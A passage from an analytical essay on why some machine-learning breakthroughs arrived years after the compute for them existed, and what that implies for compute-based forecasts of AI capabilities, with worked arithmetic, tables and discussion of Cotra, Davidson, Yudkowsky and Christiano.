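The test shows that a large supply of experiments isn't enough without good judgement about what to try and how to read the results. It doesn't show that people would have done better with the same budget. SDPO is an idea that succeeded, and no one has tested how many human teams would find it with 3,000 GPU-hours each.

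AI systems do better when success is easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes a system that made one of AlphaFold's triangle operations run more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought the system used much the same strategy as the best human programs but carried it out better. AI systems have done worse at open-ended research. In both case studies from AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the original researchers rejected the results.

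These findings may soon be out of date. In November 2026, a month after Epoch's test, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

### Near-simultaneous invention

Marginal Revolution distinguishes ideas ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century computer, from ideas behind their time, which people could have had much earlier. Ideas of their time, such as calculus and the telephone, fall between the two, and several people reach them at about the same time. If independent groups reach an idea within months of each other, something they all needed has probably just appeared.

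The strength of this evidence depends on how often people find the idea. Suppose they would find it once every ten years on average. After the first discovery, the chance of another independent one within six months is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. If a new prerequisite raises the rate to once a year, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. A second discovery that soon is therefore about eight times as likely with the new prerequisite. Finding no second discovery in that time is much weaker evidence, since it has a 95% chance without the new prerequisite and a 61% chance with it.

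*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) appeared in January, the same month as SDPO, with a similar method in which the model learns from its own judgement after seeing a worked solution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) groups both with a third paper from that year. The shared prerequisite was probably a base model good enough to learn from information in its prompt, since SDPO works better with larger models and can do worse than GRPO with weak ones. The teams may also have heard about each other's work, which would make the timing weaker evidence of a shared prerequisite.

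Two forms of residual connection appeared seven months apart in 2015, first in the highway network and then in the residual network. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced the residual network, described the two as concurrent. The new interest in deep networks after 2012 is a more likely shared prerequisite than batch normalisation, which the highway experiments didn't use. Rabe and Staats published a method similar to FlashAttention five months before it, and both teams were responding to the demand for longer texts.

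The transformer is a less clear case. Several groups tried to make translation networks less sequential in 2016 and 2017, but they arrived at different designs, so they seem to have shared a problem rather than a newly available solution. Muon and the 2015 version of diffusion had no known rivals that close, which is weak evidence that they could have come earlier. The diffusion results of 2019 and 2020 weren't independent of each other, because Ho used Song's work.

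### Hindsight and selection

A good idea looks simpler after someone has explained it. *You Could've Invented Transformers* aims for this effect by proposing a tutorial that leads from counting words to the transformer in steps that each seem natural. The essay calls this path an imaginary history. Nobody in 2016 could have followed it, because the steps include dynamic convolutions, from 2019, and the MLP-Mixer, from 2021.

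Feasibility dates are based on the compute needed for the design that worked, but nobody at the time could have picked out that design from all the others they had the compute to try. Someone with eight GPUs in 2010 could have trained a transformer in days, but without knowing the design, they could also have spent years on reasonable ideas that led nowhere.

The choice of cases also biases the average lag, which is probably longer for these seven than for a typical useful method. They are well known because they succeeded, and several attract attention because they look late. With about as many possible explanations as cases, it is also easy to find one that seems to fit each case.

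Undiscovered ideas bias the sample the other way, toward short lags. If enough compute for a method became available in 2015 and the method takes thirty years to find, it won't appear on any list of breakthroughs until 2045. The longest lags are therefore missing from the record, and nobody can tell how many there are.

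## Whether late ideas undermine forecasts based on compute

Anyone who uses compute to predict when AI capabilities will arrive has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet. Most forecasters do this by assuming that the compute needed for a capability falls by a steady percentage each year. The late breakthroughs do little to undermine this assumption as an average, but they make it a poor guide to when a particular advance will come.

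### A smooth allowance for new ideas

These forecasts usually rely on a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency of the methods

A capability arrives when effective compute reaches some required level. Suppose that with today's methods the capability would take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training run so far. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods stay the same, the wait is 4.9 years. If better methods also cut the compute required to a third each year, effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year and the wait is 2.8 years.

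Ajeya Cotra published the best-known forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, in 2020. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra put most of the weight on figures in between, and assumed that new ideas would halve the requirement every two to three years, down to a limit.

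Cotra's median date was around 2050. Epoch AI reports that the blogger Scott Alexander has argued this may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated progress in methods. Cotra's latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes the rate of improvement depend on research effort. Each time the total research done doubles, methods improve by a certain factor, and AI systems take over more of the research as they get better. In this model, progress can speed up but stays smooth.

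GATE, a 2025 model by Ege Erdil and colleagues, also models the rest of the economy. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which determines how many work tasks AI can do. Gundlach and colleagues list GATE and the scenario *AI 2027* among the forecasts that assume smooth gains in efficiency regardless of the level of compute.

### Four kinds of forecast

Some forecasters claim only that a capability won't appear before a certain amount of compute is available. Late ideas don't contradict this claim, because they arrive after the compute they needed. But the amount is hard to choose. In 2016, a forecaster might have concluded from Google's LSTM ensemble that scoring 27 BLEU on translation into German would take more than 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A year later, the smaller transformer reached that score with about a fiftieth of that compute. Even allowing for the inefficiency of ensembles,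 the forecaster's minimum would have been far too high. A minimum is safe only if it also holds for undiscovered methods, and such minimums tend to be too low to be useful.

Late ideas most weaken forecasts that a capability will appear soon after the compute for it does, since in five of the seven main cases the breakthrough came at least five years after the compute it needed. This is especially a problem for forecasts based on the brain, which assume that somebody will find a method about as good as the brain's once machines are fast enough.

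Moravec made a forecast like this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that running a humanlike program would take 10 trillion operations a second, and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The date therefore moves by twenty years depending on whether the largest or the typical computers matter, which is the question Hanson raised. Moravec's estimate also leaves out training, which takes far more computation than running the program.

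Late ideas do much less to undermine a forecast of the average rate of progress. In the 2021 conversation *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Cotra said that past trends in software already include inventions like the transformer, so extending them "folds in expectations of future transformers". Cotra also suggested that the trends include the world's mistakes. If researchers overlooked diffusion for five years, that delay has already lowered the measured rate of progress. The trend will stay about right if people keep overlooking ideas to the same extent.

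Compute is less useful for predicting the date of a particular breakthrough. In the main cases, the breakthrough came two to ten years after the compute it needed was available. A forecaster in 2016 could not have used FLOP counts to predict that AlphaFold 2 and good diffusion models were four years away.

The compute predictions in these forecasts have been fairly accurate by comparison. Epoch AI tested them by starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and assuming fourfold growth a year. This gives 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ in December 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which came out in those months, used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The test is a little generous, since trends fitted only to models from before GPT-3 would have given anything from threefold to sevenfold growth a year.

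### How many years an idea is worth

An idea that cuts the compute requirement by some factor brings a capability forward by the time compute would have taken to grow by the same factor:

years = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth of compute)

The compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the compute a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year.

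| Gain from the idea | Years, with 4.1-fold growth | Years, with 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 77 | 3.1 | 17 |

The last two rows range from Sanderson and colleagues' lowest estimate of the transformer's gain to the figure Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. Across Epoch's 90% interval for compute growth, 3.7 to 4.6, the 3.1-year figure varies only from 2.8 to 3.3 years.

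The faster rate applies to the leading companies while they keep increasing their spending. Even an idea as large as the transformer moves a forecast for them by about three years, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a date like 2050. The slower rate applies to a university group with a fixed budget, or to everyone once spending levels off. Such a group would have to wait most of a career for growth in compute to match the same idea.

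Spending will eventually have to level off. If hardware supplies a factor of 1.3 in the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute, spending and other factors supply the remaining factor of 3.2. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 billion in four years and $1 trillion in eight. Suppose compute grows at the fast rate for two more years and at the slow rate after that. A 77-fold gain from an idea would then equal nearly eight years of compute growth.

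The table's figures also hold only if no other ideas arrive in the meantime. If methods improve threefold a year anyway, the 77-fold idea saves only 1.7 years at the fast rate and 3.2 at the slow one. A forecaster who assumes threefold improvement has already included some large ideas, so a jump makes the forecast wrong only by the amount it exceeds the trend. If no large idea comes, the capability arrives later than forecast.

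### A few ideas account for most of the gain

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho (not the Ho of the diffusion papers) and colleagues used data on hundreds of models. They estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly three times a year.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct that total from individual changes. They reached a factor of 3,360 for models trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are calculated from their logarithms, which can be added.

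| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rules for model size | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rules to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two changes make up the 88% that comes from scale-dependent methods. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. It could come from better training data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, or many small improvements that the team didn't test.

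The figure of 352 is extrapolated from small models to those of 2023, across almost five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

If this is roughly right, correct measurements of the same models can give different rates of progress, depending on which old method the models are compared with. For example, a laboratory could train the same kind of transformer, a mixture of experts, every year with about four times as much compute each time and no new ideas. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, while its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of 2.

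This restores some of compute's importance. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas may come from one idea from 2017, which became more valuable every year as training runs grew. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better methods could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. If the gains from methods depend on compute in this way, a forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly should also expect slower progress in methods.

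Compute is still less important than it first seemed, because somebody had to find the transformer. The transformer's large share of the improvement also makes the average rate less dependable than Cotra's argument suggests, since an average that depends mostly on one large improvement is less steady than an average over hundreds of small ones. If changes of that size come at random, once every ten years on average, there is a 37% chance of none in the next ten years and a 26% chance of at least two.

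The same problem affects forecasts of a runaway feedback loop in AI research. In models like Davidson's, the loop can sustain itself without more chips if doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. Published estimates of this efficiency gain fall on both sides of the threshold. The Epoch AI newsletter points out that these estimates may be too high because they attribute gains to research that may have come from larger training runs. Some also assume that methods improve threefold a year, which the newsletter's author now considers too slow, and correcting that raises the estimates. On balance, the author considers a runaway loop less likely than before but doesn't rule it out.

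### How uncertain the trend is

The measurements behind the smooth trend are very uncertain. Epoch AI collected estimates of yearly improvement in the first stage of language model training, and their error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's own guess, which also covers later training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

There are few models to compare, since companies often keep their training compute secret and tests go out of date within a few years. The simplest approach is to take models of similar ability and measure how quickly their training compute falls over time. This can go badly wrong. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or 5¹² (about 244 million-fold) in a year.

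In their statistical model, Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce their estimate of the yearly growth rate to as little as one ninth of its original value.

It is also unclear whether the trend measures ideas. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Better data may explain much of the difference. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, is an extreme case. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without bringing new ones closer, so forecasts of new capabilities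 need to exclude such gains.

This uncertainty is larger than the error from missing a single idea. Over three years, twofold improvement a year multiplies efficiency by 8, and fiftyfold improvement a year multiplies it by 125,000. These gains equal 1.5 and 8.3 years of compute growth at the fast rate. The difference is nearly seven years, more than twice the gain from an idea that improves efficiency 77-fold.

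### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether a smooth trend is the right starting point for a forecast. Yudkowsky thought that unforeseen methods break trends, and that people then choose a graph on which the break looks smooth. His examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and AlphaFold 2. He didn't claim to know which trend would break next. He said he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015, and would rather bet on a portfolio of trends in the hope that a few broke upwards.

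Christiano expected large jumps mainly where few people are working. When many people compete in a field with a lot of money at stake, they find the easy improvements early, leaving a long series of small ones. Go had been neglected until DeepMind spent far more on it than anyone had before. Christiano accepted that DeepMind's best Go program was probably about ten years ahead of the old trend, but thought such jumps would become rarer as investment in AI grew.

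Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, said he would change his mind if a single discovery caused "huge kinks in loss graphs", much bigger than the transformer's, for automated programming or competition mathematics. He said that software progress on well-defined measures rarely makes jumps "like 10 year gains in 1".

The late breakthroughs give some support to each side. Two of them fit Christiano's account. Residual connections appeared in a crowded field and cut the winning ImageNet error nearly in half in a year, which was somewhat faster than in the previous two years but not much of a break in the trend. AlphaFold 2 made a much larger jump in a field where few groups had DeepMind's resources.

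The transformer is a harder case for Christiano. When it appeared, it improved the record for German translation by only two BLEU points, as one would expect in a crowded field. In 2021 he guessed that an LSTM with better normalisation would need about three times as much compute as a transformer. The later estimates of 77-fold and 352-fold suggest that the transformer was far more important than it first looked, even allowing for the use of a plain LSTM in that comparison. But xLSTM suggests that other designs could have scaled too, so progress may have depended less on this one invention.

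Forecasters also can't tell from a smooth trend in a measure like loss when useful abilities will appear. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, Gwern Branwen objected that nobody could have predicted from the loss curve at what size language models would become interesting. Branwen also called progress a series of "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves that each level off, so a trend continues only if somebody finds the next one. Christiano answered that he would happily forecast revenue, jobs or test scores instead, and that Yudkowsky should name a measure he cared about.

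Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found something to bet on. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had thought their two views equally plausible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, which is a small shift.

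### Tests against real forecasts

Protein folding offers a limited test of how well people anticipate a jump. From early 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a better than 80% chance of a breakthrough by 2031. AlphaFold 2 came in 2020, although it didn't meet the question's strict definition. The forecasters were right to expect an advance within about a decade, but they were probably surprised that it came so soon. AlQuraishi, who knew the field well, hadn't expected comparable accuracy until the late 2020s.

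AlphaFold 2 came about four years after the compute it needed was available, but several years before experts expected it. The experts were extrapolating from the progress of known methods, while the feasibility date depends on a method they couldn't have known about.

The test is weak because AlphaFold 1 had already won its contest in December 2018, so the Metaculus users knew that progress had sped up and that a rich company was working on the problem.

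Go is a second case. Before AlphaGo was widely known, the median forecast on Metaculus was about a 30% chance that a program would beat a top human player in 2016. It rose to 90% after news of AlphaGo's match against the professional Fan Hui. On a separate question, Metaculus users gave AlphaGo a 64% chance against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and it won 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the first question opened, so even the early 30% was not based on the trend alone.

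Both early forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, but we can't infer the cause from that alone, because higher spending than people expected would have produced the same error as a new method. The two errors are also not independent, since both jumps came from DeepMind, and anyone who underestimated that company would have been wrong twice.

### Building jumps into a forecast

A forecaster can replace the smooth allowance with a mixture of small improvements and occasional large ones. The capability from the start of this section, for example, needs 1,000 times today's compute. Suppose small ideas improve efficiency 1.5-fold a year, and an idea that improves it 77-fold is discovered at random, on average once in ten years. These numbers are invented, but the large idea improves efficiency about as much as the transformer did.

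| | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Compute grows 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait if the large idea doesn't come in time | 3.8 years | 10.3 years |
| Wait if it comes very soon | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Chance that it shortens the wait at all | 32% | 64% |

The large idea most likely makes no difference if compute grows quickly, because the capability arrives before the idea does, but if compute grows slowly the idea probably matters and can bring the capability forward by more than six years. Compute-based forecasts are therefore most vulnerable to new ideas when compute is growing slowly. A single median date doesn't show this, so forecasters should publish the whole range of dates.

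Choosing the sizes of the jumps is the hard part. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most individual changes improved efficiency less than 1.5-fold, a few improved it about 2-fold or more, and the transformer improved it far more than the rest. A bell curve fitted to the small changes would make another improvement as large as the transformer look almost impossible. Multiplying published gains together, by contrast, overestimates the total improvement. For changes starting from an LSTM, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the team measured only a 7.9-fold gain when it combined the changes.

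Forecasts based on compute also need separate estimates of when data and tests will be available. If a method needs a certain amount of compute, a suitable dataset and a reliable way to check its answers, it can't arrive before all three are available. For example, a company with enough compute in 2017 for the reinforcement learning used in reasoning models still had no adequate base model to train. Researchers may also take longer to recognise an improvement in a capability that has no good benchmark, as they did with diffusion while they judged it by likelihood.

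Forecasters could also look for good methods that already exist but that nobody has developed. Old papers with a sound mechanism and a small or flawed experiment are obvious candidates. The LSTM's additive memory was one such precursor to residual connections, and Shampoo was one to Muon. The most important question is whether a method's advantage grows with compute, and a first check needs only modest hardware. Gundlach and colleagues compared the slopes of LSTMs and transformers in their final experiments, which took three days on eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, a chip from 2017.

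Such checks will miss some methods and overrate others. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A method can also do worse in every small run but work at large scale, and such methods may be the hardest to find. A forecaster who tested a hundred neglected methods this way would still not know when the next breakthrough was coming, but would have some evidence of how many low-compute improvements people had missed.
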